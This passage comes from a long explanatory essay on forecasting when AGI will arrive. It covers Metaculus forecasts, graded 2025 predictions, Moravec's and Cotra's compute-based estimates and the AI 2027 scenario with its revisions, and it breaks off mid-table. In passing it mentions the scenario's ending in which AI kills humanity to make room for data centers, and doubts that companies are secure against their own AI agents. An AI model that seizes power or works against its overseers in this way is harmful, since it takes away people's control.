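Taken together, Metaculus's forecasts suggest that superintelligence will arrive before an AI that can assemble the Ferrari. The median forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for the Ferrari task. This estimate is rough, because medians don't add exactly and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. The order is odd but fits the wording of the questions, since a superintelligence might have no robotic body. Forecasters also don't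 expect merger to follow soon after AGI. They give only a 4.5 percent chance that anyone will have copied a human mind into a computer within five years after AGI.

Some published forecasts don't state the conditions for being correct. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) examines the nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, the last of which is simply "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions every year and counts one as correct only if all its conditions are met. Under this rule, two of the previous ten predictions succeeded, five partly succeeded and three failed. Lee points out that nobody can apply the rule to a prediction with no definition.

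### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a set of settled AGI forecasts to check calibration against, but many shorter-term forecasts have come due. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the newsletter AI Digest reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them came through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from a typical sample of researchers.

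| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

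These are good forecasts, although the one for FrontierMath was less remarkable than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24 percent around the time of the survey, so some respondents probably used that score as their starting point. On Cybench, many respondents expected companies not to publish high scores, since those would suggest that their models could be used for attacks.

The same people did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. They also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear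 weapons. OpenAI raised all three. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time, though three questions are a very small sample.

Forecasters with longer timelines have mostly expected slower AI progress than occurred. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. It later scored the questions that had come due by mid-2025. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. For one of these, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI achieved it in July 2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate,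 and people who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same in later forecasts, including his own. As a member of the institute's current panel, he predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Todd blames his slow forecasts on two mistakes. He assumed progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he forgot that on a typical benchmark curve a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not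 yet have much effect on economic growth or employment.

An accurate forecast for one year shows that a person understands the current trend. It is much weaker evidence that they know when AGI will arrive, because they also have to decide how high a score would amount to AGI. Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, who expected it to take decades, could have predicted the same benchmark scores for 2025. Epoch AI explains that Erdil thinks such scores are weaker evidence about real work.

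Failed short-range forecasts can be more informative. If someone forecast AGI for 2050 because she thought AI would need until then to do original mathematics, the results of 2026 have removed her reason. They hardly affect a 2050 forecast based on robots being clumsy or companies being slow to change.

### When the forecaster is an AI

AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human teams. In September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, against hundreds of entrants, though Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cautions that open tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. It also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its own benchmark. AI systems may be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result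 would affect the stock market. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts thought in November that AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

AI forecasting systems have so far succeeded mostly on questions that come due within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one system took five minutes to put a 7 percent chance on Americans catching half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for fourteen years. Developers improve these systems by giving them old data and having them predict events whose outcomes are already known. Developers can use thousands of past elections and product launches for this, but there is no past arrival of AGI to use.

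## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Forecasters have no past arrival of AGI to learn from, so some start from the human brain, the one system known to have human intelligence. They estimate how much computing the brain does, then work out when people will be able to buy that much. Kurzweil reached his date of 2029 partly this way, and one of his estimates came from Hans Moravec, who had tried the method before him.

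### Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s Moravec found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that this put him at odds with most of the field. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that human-level AI needed only new ideas, about two Newtons' and three Einsteins' worth, and that existing computers were already fast enough.

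In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates that matching the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, takes a billion instructions a second. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimates 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

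This works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Programmers had written such programs to do the retina's job, and he assumed they could write equally efficient ones for the rest of the brain.

His figures changed several times.

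| When | Basis | Operations per second | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | A million linked chips, in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo program |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10¹² | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer, in the 2020s |

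The first delays happened because nobody funded AI on the scale of the Apollo program. Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec made the target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but his forecast date hardly moved because computer prices had started falling faster. The choice of scaling method also affects the estimate. Scaling by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper would have given only 10¹² instructions per second.

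Moravec's date for the hardware was about right. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes him as saying that personal computers in 2008 had just matched a brain weighing a tenth of a gram. A human brain weighs 15,000 times as much, so if speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would take another 14 to 21 years to match it. Kurzweil's recent figure of half a trillion calculations per second for each dollar implies that $1,000 now buys five times the computing power Moravec thought was needed.

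A $1,000 computer did not become a mind when it reached that speed. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁴ a second 32 years. AI companies train models in data centers instead, and Moravec had not expected anyone to pay for that. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive originals were available. But in the same paper he predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. Copying answers his objection because it lets one expensive training run pay for itself many times over.

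Moravec also did not expect intelligence to arrive as soon as the hardware did. The summary printed with his *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence.

### Cotra's six anchors

While Moravec asked how fast a machine must be to run a mind, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computing it would take to train one. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) measures this as the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training. She forecast when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and used those dates as a guide to when such AI might arrive.

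Nobody knows how much computation that training would take, so she used six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI lists each anchor's central value and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | Training takes about as much computing as... | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized neural network needs, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
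| Genome | a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that even the highest of these is far too low.

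The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second, so over 32 years, or about a billion seconds, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations. Adjusting for machines being less efficient than brains raises this to about 10²⁷. She then raised it again, partly because such a low figure implied that existing models had a fair chance of being transformative, and they plainly were not.

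For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. This treats evolution as a random search through possible brains that ended with ours.

The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and are used to estimate how much data a network that fast would need. Networks with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, need more examples. The length of each example depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a company. In her estimates, each step up in horizon multiplies the computing needed by about 300. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.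 The genome anchor also uses a long horizon but far fewer parameters, on the theory that training would have to find something like a genome, which then builds the rest.

### When the lines cross

Cotra next estimated when someone could pay for this much computing. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country.

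A simplified calculation shows how these assumptions produce a date. It uses only the medium-horizon anchor and ignores all the limits. It assumes that in 2025 a company will spend $1 billion on training and a dollar will buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. It also assumes that, starting in 2020, better algorithms halve the computation required every two and a half years.

| Year | Operations needed | Operations affordable |
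|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10³³ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2035 | 5 × 10³² | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 10³² |

In 2025 the required computation is about 19 million times what the company can afford, a gap of 24 doublings. Better algorithms, falling prices and rising spending together narrow the gap by 1.3 doublings a year, so the company can afford the required computation after nearly 19 years, in about 2044.

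Suppose that from 2025 algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year, with everything else unchanged. The gap then closes by about 2.5 doublings a year, and the lines cross in about 2035, nine years earlier. The date is not very sensitive to errors in the anchor. Under the original assumptions, it moves by only two and a half years if the true requirement is ten times higher. Even the evolution anchor, three million times higher than the medium-horizon one, gives 2060.

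That last date is absurd, because the training run would cost nearly $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Cotra's limits on spending and progress prevent such results and are one reason her dates were later than the simplified ones. Combining all the anchors, she got an 8 percent chance that training would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The chance reached 50 percent in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chances for the near future, when regulation or other obstacles might intervene, and understated them for later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

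In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. Automating most AI research would be enough, she now thought, because the resulting AI researchers could soon develop the remaining abilities. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this moved the date two and a half years earlier in the simplified calculation.

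She has since given a 10 percent chance that, by the end of 2026, a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and still progress at more than three quarters of its previous pace. She gave a 5 percent chance that an AI would outperform the world's best expert in every field by then.

### Does the brain set a date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, thinks nobody can use the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. Brains and computer programs use their operations so differently that a machine might need far more or far fewer than a brain does, depending on the machine's design. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find methods that no smooth trend in algorithms would capture.

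Eliezer Yudkowsky thought estimates of this kind, including Moravec's, had a poor record. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Bio Anchors*, paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he grants most of the specific weaknesses people have found in the method but still considers it useful. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a crude way to get AI, but if it would work, the year it becomes affordable is roughly the latest AI should arrive, because any cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Even an uncertain bound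 can change someone's mind. Anyone who expects AI to take centuries has to explain why a training run using far more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime would not be enough. But Cotra used the model as more than a bound, since her own view in 2020 was close to its result.

Yudkowsky had a further reason to expect AI before 2050. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, did not produce AI until the 2050s, many clever people would spend the intervening decades looking for a better method, and someone would probably find one. So far deep learning has advanced quickly, and the new method he expected has not been needed.

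### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, but judges her date about twenty years too late. He relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison, which used Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Estimate from later data |
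|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times better a year | 3 times |
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 times more a year | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Spending on training | Fast growth to 2025, then 1.4 times a year | About 2.5 times a year |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Increasing |

All the errors led to underestimates of growth. Alexander estimates that effective computing, which counts both more operations and better use of them, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, because she expected the rapid rise in spending to end.

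The simplified calculation gives a rough idea of what each error was worth.

| Change from 2025 onward | Lines cross in about |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2035 |
| Affordable computing grows 3.6-fold a year | 2036 |
| Both | 2032 |

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, which is fair up to 2025. For the years after 2025, the assumption that spending would slow matters almost as much.

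Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part she had studied least. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on general intelligence. Using the study's figure unchanged would have brought the simplified date forward to 2040. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

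The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained early on that such an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered rates of progress as single numbers instead of ranges. With his own assumptions, he got a median of 2036. Sarma and colleagues want independent organizations to test influential models in this way and to keep comparing their predictions with results, as climate modelers do.

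Correcting the growth rates does not explain everything, because Crox was rerunning Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Davidson's model also includes the work that AI does on the way to AGI, which speeds up later research and makes the dates earlier. Alexander writes that this model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox had made two changes.

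| Version of Davidson's model | AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in computing and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's average over faster and slower scenarios was 2030. The growth rates account for about half of the shift. The rest comes from Crox's judgment that the best AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. If so, full automation could not be as far off as Davidson had assumed, so Crox cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The 2.5 percent figure is a guess about what AI could do in 2024, and is much harder to check than a company's spending.

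The requirement in Cotra's original was also less well supported than most readers noticed. *Open Thread 422*, a post on Alexander's blog, reports an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra's penalty for the inefficiency of machines, a factor of about 300, came partly from comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same penalty in 2000 or 2040. But she also assumed that algorithms improve about 250-fold in twenty years, so the penalty for 2000 should have been very different from the one for 2020.

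Alexander is less worried about the anchors, since the high and low ones roughly cancel out. He thinks events have ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI can now do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. He seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may still manage a task lasting hours. If anything, the success of such models favors Cotra's short-horizon anchor, as she came to think in 2022.

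Crox's second change was to estimate the computing power needed from what existing AI could do, without using the brain at all. Forecasters can use this method now, but Moravec could not, because his computers could barely follow a white line. The AI Futures Project's more recent model also starts from measured AI performance.

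## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group has since published new dates every few months, explaining its reasons and grading its earlier predictions. The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

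### A story with dates in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents can order a burrito but bungle many tasks. OpenBrain then builds the largest data centers in the world, trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, and uses its AIs in its own research. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

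The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result to make it readable. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs in a rougher scenario he wrote in 2021, which gave readers some reason to take the new one seriously.

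The scenario's 2027 date was earlier than the team's median forecasts for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that when they began writing, the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had persuaded him that AI would get good benchmark scores well before it became good at real work. By then the story was nearly finished, and 2027 was still the year he considered most likely.

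### The two models

The team published two models alongside the story. Both forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

The simpler model extrapolates the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The forecaster chooses a success rate, estimates how quickly the horizon is doubling, and decides what horizon a superhuman coder would need.

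The other model starts with RE-Bench, the set of open-ended machine-learning problems. It estimates when AI will match the best people on these, then adds the forecaster's guesses of how long AI will take to close each gap between these problems and real work. Real projects last months, involve huge codebases, and seldom come with an automatic score showing whether the last change helped.

The models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, because he thought the models might have left something out.

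### The curve that bends upward

In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long attack on both models. Titotal mainly objected to the substantial weight the team gave to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time in months is then 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …, which never exceeds 50 no matter how many doublings follow.

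| Horizon to reach | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 47 months | 31 months |
| One year of work | 65 months | 37 months |
| Ten years of work | 81 months | 41 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 50 months |

On the bending curve, the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on measurements of how good AI is today. If the horizon started at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the steady curve would reach a year of work about 30 months later, but the bending curve would reach it only six months later.

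There are decent arguments that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and steady exponential growth never reaches that point. Someone who can manage a one-year project may also need few new skills to manage a two-year one. But neither argument shows that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, or that doubling times have already begun to shrink.

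Titotal also objected that the curve fitted the evidence badly. It did not match METR's earlier measurements when run backward with the team's own settings. There were also so few measurements that many other curves, which implied very different futures, fitted them as well or better.

The team acknowledged and corrected an error in the curve on a graph they had publicized. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", the finding of a METR experiment that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. That December the team replaced both models with a new one, the AI Futures Model. By August 2026 they listed two "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons: nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree strongly about how far the curve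 bends. They kept the bending curve, however, and still expect some acceleration.

Titotal was right that the models mostly turned their makers' beliefs into numbers. The models gave a reader who doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development little reason to change her mind. Still, the horizon has grown quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that by February 2026 it was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model in which the coder arrives on the story's schedule. It was progressing at only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the erroneous graph.

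### Eight years of medians

The AI Futures Project has reconstructed both men's median dates for AGI from old posts and survey answers.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No record |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
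| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are less reliable than they look. The 2070 date is a guess based on the 30 percent chance Kokotajlo gave in 2018 to human–machine parity by 2040. He was answering a Metaculus question that requires only a two-hour exam, though he took it to mean something much harder. The 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI.

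Kokotajlo made his largest revision, of about forty years, before the end of 2020, about two years before ChatGPT was released. For more than five years afterward, his median stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland started later and more cautiously, because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward short timelines. He changed his mind when AI did much better on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he had predicted, and again after GPT-4.

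The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April. METR had improved its test, and new models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon he thought necessary for the Automated Coder from three years to one. The Automated Coder, the team's newer milestone, is slightly easier than the superhuman coder and arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

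A rough calculation shows how much these changes move the forecast. In April the longest horizon at 80 percent success was about 1.5 hours. A horizon of three years of work, or 6,000 hours, was 12 doublings away, and at 5.5 months per doubling it would be reached in late 2031. A horizon of one year was 10.4 doublings away, and at 4 months per doubling it would be reached in the autumn of 2029. Kokotajlo's actual median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both of his dates are earlier than the rough ones because progress speeds up in his model.

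The choice of tasks may matter as much as either change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon at 50 percent success is about 20 times longer on programming tasks with easy-to-check results than on METR's set. Its writer had expected a factor of about 4. On random tasks from the work of AI companies, the horizon is probably a half to a third as long as on METR's set. A 20-fold difference equals 4.3 doublings, which would take nearly a year and a half at Kokotajlo's rate.

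### The "delayed" apocalypse

*AI 2027* drew attention well outside the field. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. Much of the coverage focused on the ending in which AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centers.

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo, the leading expert behind the scenario, had pushed back his date for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Antena 3's Romanian version, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later..."), says that his team had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives May 2031 for autonomous coding and July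 2034 for superintelligence, and puts the delay at about four years.

The AI Futures Project objected to three mistakes in the English-language coverage. Some newspapers implied that the team was once confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027, which it never was. Several compared the team's old modal year, 2027, with the date the new model produced when every input was set to its median. These newspapers also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the model's website was using Lifland's settings. Comparing each man's median with his earlier one gives smaller delays.

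| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's modal year with Lifland's settings for the coder | 2027 | May 2031 | About 4 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The newspapers were right to report a delay. Kokotajlo wrote in November that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But the newspapers misreported the size of the delay, whose opinion had changed, and how sure the team had originally been. Antena 3 does mention that 2027 was only the "most likely" date and that some of the team expected it to take longer, but its headline doesn't reflect this.

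The way the team presented its forecasts made these mistakes easy. They put a year in the title. They admit that they did not prominently display their old medians or their new modal year, so a reporter who wanted to compare median with median or mode with mode would have had to search for the numbers. They did state on the website that the dates shown were Lifland's, but they put this explanation in the corner of the page, and most people associate the project with Kokotajlo. On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the scenario's page explaining that 2027 was a modal year. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

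Three months after the headlines, both men's medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

### From a speedup of 2 to a speedup of 20

By the summer of 2026, the team wanted a method that depended less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If a programmer with AI does in one day what would otherwise take two, the speedup is 2. A speedup of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track the excess over 1 and assume it grows exponentially.

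Kokotajlo estimated the current speedup at 2 and thought it would be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. The amount by which the speedup exceeds 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the coder would arrive in May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain, but they do not matter equally.

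| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speedup needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current speedup is 4 | September 2027 |
| Current speedup is 1.2 | May 2029 |

The threshold of 20 is the hardest input to justify, but raising it to 32, the full model's figure, delays the forecast by only four months. The current speedup matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in an experiment that might make them work without it. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, gave an average of 4, though they may be overrating their own product.

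The doubling time comes largely from the same employees. Their estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that progress was slower. Exaggeration by the employees would not affect the growth rate much unless it grew with their enthusiasm.

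A commenter on the AI Futures Project post raised a more basic problem. A company would dismiss its programmers only if AI could work without them. If some necessary step always needs a person, the company can't do without her, even if AI makes her a hundred times faster. The full model is meant to address this by estimating when AI can do the whole range of coding tasks, but the simple version assumes that 20 is enough.

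The team also added a method based on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities, so they extended that trend to the revenue they would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I would not make much of the agreement, because one man chose the inputs to all three. The team acknowledges that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already thought, and that Lifland had seen the simple method's results before settling his own numbers.

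Each forecaster then adjusted the combined result to allow for whatever the model left out.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ by about two years at the median and forty years at the 90 percent date. Lifland allows much more for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. His caution has helped him before, since he now thinks his 2030 median for the superhuman coder was better than the earlier model's date of December 2028.

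### Grading the story

Because the scenario gives dates and quantities for many developments, the team can compare it with actual events. They calculate a pace for each quantity, so that something that took twice as long as in the scenario has a pace of 50 percent. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65 percent. By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the measures and the averaging method.

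As with Kurzweil's 86 percent, the score depends partly on how the grader divides up the list of predictions. In February the team averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, then across them, and got 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. The team thought the lower figures were the better guide.

Some predictions missed clearly:

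- The story has AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025. The score was 72 percent when they wrote and reached only 74.5 percent.
- AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
- In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges its country's AI projects and throws its weight behind acquiring chips. The team has seen no sign of this.
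- OpenBrain protects itself against criminal hackers and disloyal insiders. The team doubts that real companies are secure even against their own AI agents.
- Public concern about AI rises. The survey they chose to measure it showed no progress, and they call this their biggest error.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the AI 2027 scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about seven months.

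Not all of these misses affect the forecast date. Public concern has little effect on when AI learns to program. The speedup of AI research matters far more, and in August it was well behind the scenario, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The actual speedup therefore started from a lower level than the scenario had assumed.

February's 65 percent and the higher August figure are not quite comparable, because in August the AI Futures Project dropped old predictions from the calculation. These included the predicted benchmark scores for mid-2025, among them the SWE-bench prediction that had missed badly. New data had also pointed to a faster pace.

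The team turns a pace into a date by stretching the story's calendar. They write that at 75 percent of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their calculation, in a footnote, starts in April 2025 and treats the coder as due at the beginning of 2027, 21 months later. Dividing 21 months by 0.75 gives 28, which moves the date to the start of August 2027. But in the story the superhuman coder appears in March 2027, about 23 months after publication.

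| Pace compared with the story | Coder due at the start of 2027 | Coder due in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
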